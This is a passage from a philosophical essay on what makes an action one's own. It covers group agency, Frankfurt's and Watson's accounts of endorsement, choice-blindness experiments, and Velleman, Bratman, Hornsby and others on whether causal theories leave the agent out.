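Ana and Carla accept the first proposition, Ben and Carla the second, and Ana and Ben the third. Each proposition has two supporters, so a procedure that treats members and propositions equally must accept all three or reject all three. If the committee accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it must hold that she has both qualifications and experience while denying that she has either. A premise-based rule avoids this result because it treats propositions differently, with the committee voting on the premises but not on the conclusion.

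### Whether the rule makes the committee an agent

List and Pettit point out that groups often have to answer for their decisions, to members or outsiders, and so have to connect each decision with their others. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority supported each of the earlier decisions, but a majority might also oppose the cuts, which could leave the party with a programme it can't carry out. If the party treats its earlier decisions as commitments, it may have to accept the cuts or reconsider one of those decisions.

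A party that does this reasons from its own past judgements, even when most of its members would prefer a different conclusion. This is the main reason to think such a rule makes a group an agent. An agent needs beliefs and goals that fit together well enough to guide what it does. The promotion committee's three majority votes can't guide it, because two of them support promoting the employee and the third forbids it. A premise-based rule gives the committee a single position to act on, which is not just the majority's view on the promotion. The rule does for the committee roughly what Korsgaard thinks a constitution does for a person.

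In their later book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit conclude that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that their central argument for this is invalid. That argument starts from the facts that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that the group's view on one proposition often depends on its members' views about others. Neither fact seems to rule out a reduction, since anyone who knows the rule and has the whole table of votes can work out what the committee will decide.

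But the committee can be the author of its actions even if the critics are right about reduction. The members' votes don't stop the committee from being the one that acts, just as the activity of a woman's nerves doesn't stop her from being the one who raises her arm.

A more serious worry is that having a consistent rule may be much too weak a requirement. A spreadsheet could apply the premise-based rule to three columns of answers, and nobody would say the spreadsheet had promoted the employee. The committee's members can also recheck the evidence about her experience if the result seems absurd, and once they have decided, they can raise her salary and defend the decision if a colleague complains. A group that passed consistent resolutions but never carried them out would lack what Plato calls spirit.

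Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, doubts that a theory based on intentions can show that groups are agents, because such theories require mental states that only human beings seem to have. She prefers Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency, and argues that a group that is not itself alive can meet them because its members are. List and Pettit's account requires less than a full human mind, since it treats a judgement as an act of assent or denial, which a committee can perform by voting. It is less clear whether such an act expresses the committee's own belief.

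### How much integration is enough

Korsgaard sets a very high standard for people. She describes a perfectly just person who remains in command of herself even on the rack. She argues that nobody can choose to be a person who falls apart under certain conditions, because that would make their commitment to their own unity conditional. People who break under torture can still have been sincerely committed to keeping a secret, even though they failed to keep it.

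The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether agents need so much unity, using Korsgaard's own comparison with politics. A state that tried to make everything within its borders its own action would be totalitarian. Democracies come closer to this in wartime, when they ration food and manage factories, but otherwise they leave most activity to people who often compete with each other. Such a state doesn't set the price of bread, but it can still build a road. Similarly, a person might leave many of her conflicts unresolved and still be the author of her actions.

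Cases of ambivalence suggest that this is right. Chappell mentions the view, familiar from Martha Nussbaum and Bernard Williams, that it can be rational to be conflicted because different values really do conflict. Suppose a woman arranges for her father to move into a nursing home while still suspecting that she ought to look after him herself. She visits several homes, compares their costs and signs the forms. Her doubts may never go away, and perhaps they shouldn't, but the arrangement is plainly her doing.

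The case would be different if her ambivalence kept the parts of the plan from working together. Suppose she signs the forms one day, cancels them the next and signs them again a week later. Each signature is still hers, but it is no longer clear that she is moving her father into a home. Jeremy is in a similar position. He set out to study for his exam, but he takes a walk and goes to a bar instead of studying, though these are still his actions.

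Longer projects therefore need integration over longer periods. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who expects to inherit large estates and to become conservative with age. He signs a contract, which only his wife can revoke, to give the land to the peasants, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself and fails as an agent, because he treats his future reasons as obstacles. Garnett answers that a thoroughly virtuous person who expected to become corrupt might have a duty to do the same. Signing the contract is certainly the young man's own action, but if his older self protests as the peasants take over the land, it is much less clear that he is giving it to them.

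On this view, only the parts involved in an action need to be integrated, and only for as long as the action lasts. A committee whose members detest each other can reject an application in an afternoon, but it may be unable to follow a consistent policy for a year.

An ordinary thermostat has nothing to integrate. It has one sensor and one switch, and no motives or judgements that could conflict with its response to the temperature. We could call it perfectly unified, but only in the way that a pebble is, because it is so simple.

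Conflict becomes possible when there are two devices. Suppose one thermostat runs a heater whenever a room is below 70 degrees, and another runs an air conditioner whenever it is above 66. At 68 degrees, both the heater and the air conditioner run. If they are equally powerful, the room may stay at 68 for hours, but neither thermostat is set to produce that result, and nothing in the room takes account of the energy wasted by running both. A controller that could turn one of them off would settle the conflict, much as the premise-based rule settles the committee's. A single thermostat never has such a conflict to settle, so the fact that its parts work together is no evidence that anything it does counts as its own action.

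## Reflection: endorsing or rejecting one's own motives

Reflection means considering one's own motives and then endorsing or rejecting them. For example, a woman may notice that she is about to criticise a colleague out of envy, decide that she doesn't want to act from envy, and say nothing. A giraffe that runs from a lion, by contrast, doesn't consider whether it wants to act from fear. On the strong reading of authorship, a system governs its action through its own endorsement, so we need to know what endorsement is and why it should have any special authority.

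### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. It relies on three definitions:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as a desire to take a drug.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire.
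- A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire should be the one that moves one to act.

A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. This is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. A student has a second-order volition if she wants her desire to study, rather than her desire for a beer, to determine what she does. She must already have some desire to study for it to have this effect.

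Frankfurt thinks only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. He uses the word "wanton" for a creature that has desires but no such volitions, and he counts animals, very young children and perhaps some adults as wantons. A wanton can be clever about getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with drug addicts who all have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt says the addict identifies with the desire to abstain and withdraws from the craving, so the addict can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. But Frankfurt grants that the craving is literally the addict's own desire. The addict finds a dealer, counts out the money and takes the drug on purpose, so he is the author of his action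 in the weak sense, unlike a person whose hand shakes from a tremor. He isn't the author in the strong sense, and probably not in the middle sense either, because taking the drug goes against what he stands for.

The wanton addict may also want both to take the drug and to abstain, but he has no view about which desire should move him to act. He too is an author only in the weak sense. Frankfurt says that this addict has no identity apart from his first-order desires. If so, his action cannot express or go against anything beyond those desires.

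The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the addict's will isn't free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not, but that he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it. The craving moves him to act both because of his physical condition and because he wants it to. He resembles Jones, who does on his own what Black would otherwise have made him do.

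This works only if the addict's wish contributes to what he does. A passenger may be delighted that her train is going to Edinburgh, but her delight has no effect on where it goes. If the willing addict's approval had as little effect, he would agree with his action without governing it, and he would not be its author in the strong sense. But he is ready to restore the craving, as the driver who coasts downhill is ready to brake, which suggests that his approval has more influence than the passenger's delight.

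### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a second-order volition should settle which of the unwilling addict's desires is his own, since it is only another desire. When the addict wants his desire to abstain to win, two desires oppose the craving instead of one, but this doesn't explain why they are more his own than the craving is. We could add a third-order desire that supports the second-order one, but the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end. A person might even be a wanton about his second-order desires, indifferent to which of them wins.

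A heating system can have the same structure. Suppose a thermostat keeps a bedroom at 68 degrees and a controller lowers the thermostat's set point at night. The controller regulates the thermostat, but nobody would say that it endorses a cold bedroom, and adding a second controller to supervise the first would not change that.

Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson replies that stopping there is arbitrary unless the commitment has some authority of its own. If it does, the commitment could just as well be to a course of action, such as abstaining, and we would not need the hierarchy of desires.

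Watson starts instead from the difference between wanting something and thinking it good. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby sees nothing good in drowning it. More often, people see some good in what they want but want it more than they think it deserves. A desire counts as a value because of its source, not its object, since a man may want to eat because he is hungry or because he thinks he ought to keep his strength up.

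Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system from her motivational system. The first consists of the considerations that lead her to judge what is best, all things considered, and the second of those that move her to act. She acts freely when her judgement about what is best determines what she does. A kleptomaniac's thefts are unfree because his urge to steal operates independently of his values.

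On this account, people mostly ask what is worth doing rather than which of their desires they want to act on. A woman who concludes that she should visit her mother will usually want to act on her desire to visit, but only because she thinks the visit worthwhile.

Watson argues that values avoid the same regress. A person can reject one of her values, but only on the basis of others, and if she rejected all of them at once, she would have no basis for judging anything. This is a better stopping point than Frankfurt's, but it shows only that a person must have some standpoint, not that each of her judgements belongs to it.

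Upbringing makes this harder to decide. Watson describes people who learned as children that divorce is always wrong and remain averse to it when they no longer see any justification for staying married. He doesn't count this aversion as a value. But if their upbringing had also shaped their considered judgement, his theory would count the resulting value as their own. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson objects that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and he concedes in a footnote that the problem applies equally to his own theory.

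People can also fail to care about what they judge most valuable. Frankfurt observes in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005) that we recognise the value of many things we have no interest in pursuing. Conversely, parents may love a child in whom they see no particular merit, and looking after that child seems as much their own action as anything could be. Watson later accepted in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that his account was too rationalistic, because a person can fully embrace a course of action that she doesn't judge to be best. But his objection to the hierarchy doesn't depend on that account, and Frankfurt spent years trying to answer it.

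### Decision, wholeheartedness and satisfaction

Frankfurt's first long reply was *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988). As Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, he admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" but denied that stopping had to be arbitrary. In his comparison, someone who has added up a bill can always check the total again, but she can reasonably stop if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person who finds no conflict or doubt about a desire can decide in its favour and stop there, and Frankfurt holds that this decision makes the desire fully her own.

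Deciding against a desire need not remove it. Frankfurt imagines a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success but also notices a jealous wish to hurt him. If the man sides with his wish to congratulate, the jealousy may remain, but it now conflicts with the man himself and not just with another of his desires.

The comparison with arithmetic has a weakness. A bill has a correct total, so adding it up again provides evidence about that total. If there is also a right answer about which desire to support, a person stops because she thinks she has found it, and her judgement about what is worth doing seems to be what matters, as Watson thought. If there is no right answer, we can infer from her stopping only that she has no further doubts.

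Decisions also don't always last. A smoker may decide without reservation to act on his desire for good health, and within days be smoking contentedly again. In his later lectures, Frankfurt stresses that we often can't control what we care about, which is a reason to doubt that a decision alone can make a desire one's own.

In his 1991 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt relied on satisfaction instead. A person is satisfied, in his sense, when she has no tendency to change her condition, and she is wholehearted about a desire when she is satisfied with her endorsement of it. This ends the regress because satisfaction is only the absence of an inclination to change, not a further attitude that would itself need endorsement.

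But people can lack that inclination for bad reasons. Suppose the unwilling addict tries to stop for ten years, fails every time and finally becomes too tired to mind. Frankfurt allows that a person can accept a motive in "weary resignation" and thereby make its force her own, so the craving may now belong to the addict. Frankfurt could reply that someone who would still take an easy cure isn't satisfied. But if exhaustion removed even that wish, it would be strange to conclude that the addict now governs what he does. Peeters also finds satisfaction too weak a condition, and thinks it conflicts with Frankfurt's view of persons as active.

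Satisfaction fits better in an account of the middle reading. A woman who stopped worrying about her bluntness long ago, but never approved of it, may accept that her blunt remarks express who she is. Frankfurt describes such acceptance as our default condition, so familiar that we hardly notice it.

Other critics doubt that wholeheartedness is a good ideal. Freud's patient the Rat Man both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman argued that this response made him ill and resembles what Frankfurt recommends. According to Peeters, Frankfurt answered that repression makes a desire unconscious, whereas a person can reject a desire while fully aware of it. That seems a fair answer. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that ambivalence sometimes contributes to wellbeing. Ambivalence also seems compatible with self-government, since a man torn between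 his job and his family can decide to go to his daughter's concert, and go, while still torn.

### Korsgaard on reflective distance

*The Activity of Reason* (Korsgaard, 2009) explains why people need to endorse their motives at all. Korsgaard thinks animals perceive things as already calling for a response. A cat, for example, simply sees a mouse as something to chase.

People are also aware that their perceptions and desires are inclining them to act. A man who notices that he is drawn to a cake has to decide whether to eat it. Korsgaard calls this gap between inclination and action reflective distance. The inclination would simply cause an animal to eat, but the man can treat it as a consideration to accept or reject, and Korsgaard holds that he must be able to endorse its influence before he can act. If he endorses it, it becomes his reason, which she defines as a ground of belief or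 action that the person has endorsed.

Korsgaard's claim that people can't act on a desire without endorsing it is too strong as a description of human action. The unwilling addict is aware of his craving and rejects it, but it still moves him. A man may decide not to have a second slice of cake, notice that he is about to break his resolution, and have one anyway. Korsgaard could say that he endorsed his desire for a moment, but if doing something always counted as endorsing the motive for it, the unwilling addict would endorse his craving too. Her claim is more plausible as an account of strong authorship. A desire can move a person to act without her endorsement, but then she doesn't govern the action.

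The gap also probably doesn't open very often. Someone who takes an umbrella because it is raining thinks about the rain, not about her desire to keep dry. Korsgaard needs to claim only that this person could have thought about her desire. But this makes reflection a background capacity rather than something that precedes every action.

Watson's question also arises for Korsgaard, because endorsing a motive is another event in a person's mind. She again answers it by appealing to principles that unify the person.

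### Acting without endorsement

Since Frankfurt holds that a walking spider moves its own legs, even he must accept that weak authorship doesn't require reflection.

In 1971 Frankfurt allowed that some animals appear to deliberate and make decisions. In his later lectures he says that they can't make decisions, because making up one's mind is something a mind does to itself. He still grants that an insect dodging his hand behaves intelligently. The jumping spider *Portia*, with its hour-long detour, fits his earlier view better. It seems to have chosen between ways of catching its prey, and this doesn't obviously require it to ask whether it wants hunger to move it.

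Small children raise the same problem for the middle reading. A three-year-old who brings her blanket to her crying brother shows something about what matters to her, though she has never asked whether she wants affection to move her. If caring about something is enough for an action to express where one stands, as Sripada holds, she is the author of this action in the middle sense. Frankfurt could answer that her impulses happen to be kind that day. But if she comforts her brother whenever he cries, gives up things she likes to do it and is upset when she fails, this looks much more like caring than a passing impulse.

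Adults rarely reflect on skilled actions. An experienced driver brakes and changes gear while talking about something else. Frankfurt's theory allows for this, since he says endorsement may be thoughtless and spontaneous, and that some people are naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind. A driver who moves to a country with different rules will retrain her habits, which is good evidence that her standing attitudes control them. If she has tried for years to stop biting her nails, her attitudes evidently don't control that habit, but she is still the one who bites them.

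### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two men hunting for escaped slaves ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds that he can't give Jim up. He says the man is white and lets them suspect smallpox on the raft, so they keep away. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do right.

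Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) discusses the case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly goes further in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), arguing that Huck deserves moral credit for protecting Jim, even though doing so goes against Huck's considered judgement. Huck has spent weeks talking with Jim about his hopes and fears, and has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he never puts this into words. Arpaly argues that Huck is therefore responding to the facts that make it wrong to betray Jim, even though he doesn't recognise them as moral reasons.

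Theories based on endorsement have trouble with Huck's case. On Korsgaard's definition, Huck has no reason to protect Jim, because he hasn't endorsed his motive. She also says that, in a sense, a person ought to do what he tells himself to do, even if he should have told himself something else. In that sense, Huck ought to turn Jim in. Frankfurt similarly holds that a desire gives a person no reason to act unless he identifies with it. His example is a loving father with a sudden, inexplicable desire to kill his son. Frankfurt is surely right that this desire gives the father no reason to kill him, but it is much harder to believe that Huck has no reason to protect his friend.

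Watson might say that Huck's conscience is only the product of his upbringing, like the aversion to divorce in Watson's example. But the people in that example no longer see any justification for their aversion, whereas Huck believes he is doing wrong.

Frankfurt has a better reply for a later scene, in which Huck writes a letter to Jim's owner and then tears it up, declaring that he will go to hell. Second-order volitions don't have to be moral judgements, so Huck may endorse his loyalty to Jim while believing it wicked. But in the canoe he just finds that he can't do what he set out to do, without endorsing his loyalty.

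Huck's loyalty differs from the unwilling addict's craving, though neither is endorsed, because it is connected with much else in his life. Earlier, for example, he plays a cruel trick on Jim and then apologises, although apologising to a slave goes against what he has been taught. The addict's craving may have no connection with anything he cares about. Huck's lie expresses who he is, so reflective endorsement isn't necessary for the middle reading. It may still be necessary for the strong reading, because in the canoe he doesn't govern himself by anything he has endorsed.

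### Inducing a feeling of authorship

If endorsement is to govern action, a person's view of what she is doing must influence what she does. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley raised a doubt about this in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999). They proposed that people infer that they caused an action, much as they infer other causes. On their account, a person feels that she willed an action when she has a thought just before it, the thought fits the action, and she sees no other likely cause.

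They tested this on 51 students. Each student had a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters, and both rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty small objects, such as a swan and a car, and stopped it every half minute or so. Both wore headphones. The student heard music and occasional words, and believed the partner heard something similar.

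On four trials, the partner heard instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object. The student heard the name of that object 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. After each stop, the student marked a line to show how much she had intended it, from 0% (simply allowed it to happen) to 100% (fully intended it).

The average rating for these forced stops was 52%. It was around 60% when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, and around 45% when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. The timing of the word therefore affected how much students thought they had intended a stop that the partner had been told to produce.

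Later experiments found similar effects. Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner (2005) had people press a key to stop a square moving on a screen while the computer moved another. The computer determined where the square stopped, but people felt more responsible for the result if that position had flashed up beforehand. In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Betsy Sparrow and Lea Winerman had people watch themselves in a mirror while someone behind them reached forward, with arms placed where their own would be. Those who heard the instructions for each gesture in advance felt more control over the arms, though their ratings stayed low.

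Wegner took such findings to support the view that conscious will is an illusion. Critics, including Eddy Nahmias and Alfred Mele, have objected that mistakes in unusual situations don't show that conscious intentions never cause actions. The cursor experiment is especially ambiguous because two people were moving one board and the student couldn't tell who had stopped it, so a rating near the middle of the scale was a reasonable answer. The difference of about 15 points also comes from a small sample, with four forced stops each.

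The experiment gives evidence that the feeling of having intended something is fallible. It provides little evidence about endorsement, because nobody asked the students whether they wanted to be moved by the motive they had. A person can also feel that he intended an action without endorsing his motive. An unwilling addict, for example, may feel very clearly that he is the one reaching for the drug while rejecting the desire that makes him do it.

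### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) came closer to testing endorsement in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of those trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

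Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Even when the experimenters included every suspicion mentioned later, the figure was no more than 26%. Most people explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

Of the participants who had reported nothing, 84% later said they would have noticed such a swap if it had happened. They probably wouldn't have said this if they had just seen one, though some participants may have noticed and been too polite to say so.

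The effect also occurs with tastes and moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had 180 supermarket customers choose between two jams or two teas and then try their choice again. Customers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey about moral principles and current issues, and secretly reversed two of the statements they had rated. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said.

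The man who praised the earrings can't have been giving his actual reason, because the woman he chose wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues also found that people explained swapped and genuine choices with very similar detail, emotion and confidence, which suggests that people may invent some of their reasons even when nobody has tricked them. So endorsing an action afterwards is poor evidence that a person did it, or did it for the reason they give. But the original choices were still the participants' own, because the man, for example, looked at two faces and pointed to the one he preferred, even if he couldn't say why.

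Frankfurt could reply that most people don't care which of two strangers is prettier. He contrasts things we care about with idle inclinations, such as wanting to flick away a crumb, and a choice between photographs is more like an idle inclination. The moral survey is harder to dismiss, both for Frankfurt and for Watson, who partly identifies a person's values with the principles she is willing to defend. Many participants were willing to defend a principle and, a few minutes later, its opposite. A defender of endorsement can still say that commitments people have lived by for years would be more stable than survey answers, and these experiments don't test that.

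Endorsement can influence what people choose next, even when it rests on a mistake about what they chose before. In a later study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose again between the same pairs of faces. Those who had accepted a swapped photograph as their own choice were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected.

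## Whether a causal account leaves the agent out

Frankfurt and Watson both looked to a person's mental states to explain what makes an action fully her own, though they disagreed about which states matter. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), David Velleman asked how any mental state could do what we ordinarily say the person does.

Velleman started from the causal theory of action, which he called the standard story. In the version he discussed, a man's desire and belief cause an intention, which causes his body to move. Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*, quotes Velleman's complaint that in this story "nobody—that is, no person—does anything". In it, the man is only the place where these events happen.

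Clarke points out that Velleman didn't mean this quite literally. Velleman accepted that the standard story gives sufficient conditions for an action, but denied that it describes full-blooded human action, in which the person takes an active part.

In one of Velleman's examples, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. He later realises that old grievances had led him, without his noticing, to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies hurtful. His desires caused an intention and the intention caused his replies, as in the standard story. Yet he might say that his resentment was speaking, not he.

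### A motive that nobody can disown

Velleman's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In full-blooded action, a person considers her motives and takes sides between them.
2. There is no irreducible causation by persons, so some mental state in her must do this work.
3. A motive that she can consider and disown can't do it, because she is the one who does the considering.
4. She can disown any ordinary desire, and also any of her second-order desires or values.
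5. So the work must fall to a motive that drives the considering itself, and that she can't disown while she goes on considering.

His candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Suppose a woman wonders whether to give up this desire. If she looks for reasons for and against doing so, the desire is already moving her. She might lose it through a brain injury, but then she would no longer be weighing her motives.

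Suppose that her desire to shout at her son has a strength of 6 and her desire to stay calm has a strength of 5, to use made-up numbers. With no other motive, she would shout. But if she sees that she has better reasons to stay calm, her desire to act in accordance with reasons adds, say, 2 to the weaker side, and she stays calm. We would say that she controlled herself, and Velleman thinks that her desire to act in accordance with reasons exercised that control.

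Velleman's account looks like the Combat Model that Korsgaard criticizes, with a third force added. Korsgaard objected that someone who regards her principle as one more force is only watching the conflict. Velleman can answer that an agent can't stand back and watch this third force while it is making her stand back.

But it is unclear which desire he means. A desire to act for some reason or other is hard to lose without ceasing to be an agent, but it can't favour calm over shouting, because she has some reason for each. A desire to act for the best reasons would favour calm, but people can lose that desire and still act; a man who no longer cares whether his reasons are good may still plan a robbery.

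Velleman later describes the motive differently. In Ward's summary, an agent is a system with a drive to act in ways that make sense to itself. Velleman (2014), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, holds more generally that action has a constitutive aim, something that counts as success in any action. The new description allows for degrees, since one action can make more sense to a person than another. But once the man in the example knows about his resentment, insulting his friend may make perfect sense to him.

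The third premise is also doubtful. A motive may represent a person while she accepts it, even if she could disown it later. Similarly, an ambassador represents her government while she holds the post, even though it could recall her.

### Policies that speak for a person

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman agrees with Velleman that the standard story doesn't explain self-government, but he denies that we need a motive that nobody can disown. He appeals instead to self-governing policies, which are a person's policies about which desires to treat as reasons when she deliberates. She can reconsider and revise these policies, but until she does, they have the authority to determine where she stands.

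Policies get their authority from what they do over time. Bratman accepts a broadly Lockean view of personal identity, on which psychological connections make someone the same person from one year to the next. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), he argues that attitudes have a claim to represent a person, rather than being mere "wiggles in the psychic stew", if they organise her thought and action over time and so help to supply those connections.

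Suppose Nora once said something cruel to her sister in a temper, and they didn't speak for a year. Since then she has had a policy about anger, which is to give no weight to her wish to hurt someone when she decides what to say to them.

One afternoon a colleague presents Nora's work as his own. She is furious, and she thinks of a remark that would humiliate him in front of everyone. The policy limits what she counts as a reason to act, but it allows her to be angry and to speak up. She has good reasons to correct the record, because the colleague has misled people about who did the work and she needs the credit for a promotion. Under the policy, she doesn't count hurting him as a reason to make the remark. She sends their manager the dated drafts and leaves the remark out.

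The wish to humiliate him may be Nora's strongest feeling that afternoon, but it will probably be gone by the weekend. Her policy connects what she does now with the quarrel that led her to adopt it, her polite answer to the neighbour last month, and what she expects of herself next year. That is why Bratman thinks the policy, rather than the wish, represents her.

Bratman discusses someone with a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner, because a second would spoil the evening's work. Halfway through dinner, he judges that a second glass would be better than stopping, just this once. Nora might waver in the same way and conclude that this colleague, just this once, deserves the remark. Bratman gives two reasons for keeping to the policy. The judgement about this one occasion guides only what she does now, so it has a weaker claim to count as her own standpoint. She also knows that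 she would later regret making the remark and would be glad to have held it back.

Bratman thinks, however, that a present judgement should normally override an earlier policy. Otherwise we would be guilty of policy worship. If Nora discovered that her policy had made her too gentle with a bully, and that she would regret it, she would have good reason to revise the policy.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, adds that managing oneself isn't always governing oneself. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens. This works, but he isn't in control while they sing. If Nora asked a friend to hide her phone until she had calmed down, she would be doing much the same.

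Bratman also considers Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, then decides to fight instead, although he thinks neither of the values behind these choices outweighs the other. Each choice follows from something he values, so he may govern himself at both times. But Bratman thinks the young man governs himself less well over time than he would have if he had kept to his first decision.

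Stability over time isn't enough for authority. *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (Hinchman 2017) gives the example of an unwilling addict who is also a planner. For years he might set money aside every Friday and arrange his work around his dealer's hours, while wishing that the craving didn't move him. His plans organise his life at least as thoroughly as Nora's policy organises hers. Bratman can reply that a plan to buy drugs isn't a policy of treating the craving as a reason. This seems right, but then the authority of Nora's policy must come partly from its content, not only from how it organises her life.

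In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) doubts that ordinary people have such policies, which tell a person to treat some end as a reason when she deliberates, and to do so because of the policy itself. A considerate man doesn't seem to have anything so elaborate in mind. If he has a policy, it is probably just to be considerate. Hornsby also objects that a person isn't self-determining only when a special state causes her action. Someone who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper on her way to the bus probably isn't consulting a policy, but her actions aren't defective.

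Nora therefore fits Bratman's account better than most people would. If her brother has never wanted to hurt anyone, he needs no policy about anger, and his mild replies express who he is at least as well as hers express who she is. A policy explains how Nora governs herself despite a contrary motive, which is a narrower task than explaining how a person takes part in her own actions.

### Mele on taking part badly

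Alfred Mele thinks Velleman has misdiagnosed the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he replies that agents deliberate, decide and act, and that no desire can be the agent because desires do none of these things. He takes a human agent to be simply a human being who acts.

This objection is a little unfair to Velleman, who claimed that a desire plays the agent's role, not that it can do everything an agent can, such as order lunch. A mechanical pump can likewise do a heart's work without being a heart. But on this reading, the desire explains only one part of what the woman does when she controls herself, and she is still the one who does it.

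Mele's other point is stronger. A person who doesn't identify with his motive may still take part in the action, though in a defective way. The man who quarrelled with his friend chose words to hurt him and stopped when the friend left. In anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury, a hand makes movements against the person's will. Nothing the person wants explains those movements, whereas the man's resentment is his own even if he disapproves of it.

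On Mele's view, the standard story was meant to explain only intentional action. It may need additions to explain self-controlled or wholehearted action, but that doesn't mean it leaves the agent out of other intentional actions. Velleman had already conceded that it gives sufficient conditions for mere action, so he and Mele disagree less than their language suggests. Both think the resentful man acted, but they disagree about whether failing to identify with his motive means he didn't participate in the action. Mele seems to be right, because otherwise it would be hard to say who insulted the friend.

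### Hornsby on looking for the agent inside

Hornsby rejects the standard story altogether, even for the resentful man. In *Agency and Alienation*, she argues that Velleman's extra state is "too little too late". It is too little because agents are whole human beings, not the inhabitants of their minds, and too late because the person was already involved in everything that led up to the action.

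Hornsby imagines that somebody gives Jane a detailed account of impulses and neural transmission without mentioning any organism in which they occur. Jane learns how a limb comes to move, but she can't find anyone in the account who moves it. David Hume had a similar difficulty. He noticed that an act of will affects nerves and "animal spirits" before it affects a limb, and concluded that we can move only these spirits, not our limbs. Hornsby thinks this conclusion is plainly false, and that Hume reached it because he looked for agency in a chain of events.

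However, Jane may be unable to find an organism in the account simply because its writer left the organism out. An account of a flood in terms of water molecules might never mention a river, but the river still flooded. Hornsby shows that a list of inner events doesn't tell us who acted, but those events may still amount to somebody's acting.

Her argument about omissions is more effective. A woman who wants revenge on a producer might spoil his show by putting a sleeping tablet in the star's drink, or by failing to turn up. Wanting revenge explains both in the same way. But if she stays at home, there may be no bodily movement that counts as spoiling the show, so her desire has nothing to cause in the way the standard story requires. Anscombe made a similar complaint about Davidson. Defenders can restrict the story to bodily actions, but they then need a different account of the woman who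 stays at home, even though we explain her conduct in the same way.

In place of the standard story, Hornsby suggests that someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it and, in doing so, exercises her capacity to raise it, so that the arm goes up because she tries. She accepts that this account is circular. The circularity matters little for people, since we already know that they can raise their arms. But the account is much less useful for a bacterium or a thermostat, because we would first have to know whether the system has a capacity to do things, which is what we wanted to find out.

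### Agents as causes

Another way to include the agent in a causal account is agent causation, the view that she herself causes something and that her causing it doesn't consist in one event causing another. Timothy O'Connor, who defends the view in *Agent causation*, prefers to describe people as "not wholly moved movers" rather than unmoved movers. Defenders of agent causation disagree about what an agent causes. Some say she causes her actions. Hornsby says she causes their results, so a driver who slams on the brakes causes the car to stop but doesn't cause her action of slamming on them.

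Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, states the underlying argument in two premises, that agents cause the results of their actions and that if agents are causes, events are not. If both are true, an account in terms of events must be wrong. Richard Taylor, the critic of Rosenblueth and Wiener, accepted the second premise in 1966, when he wrote that if he sometimes causes something, no event distinct from him can be its real cause.

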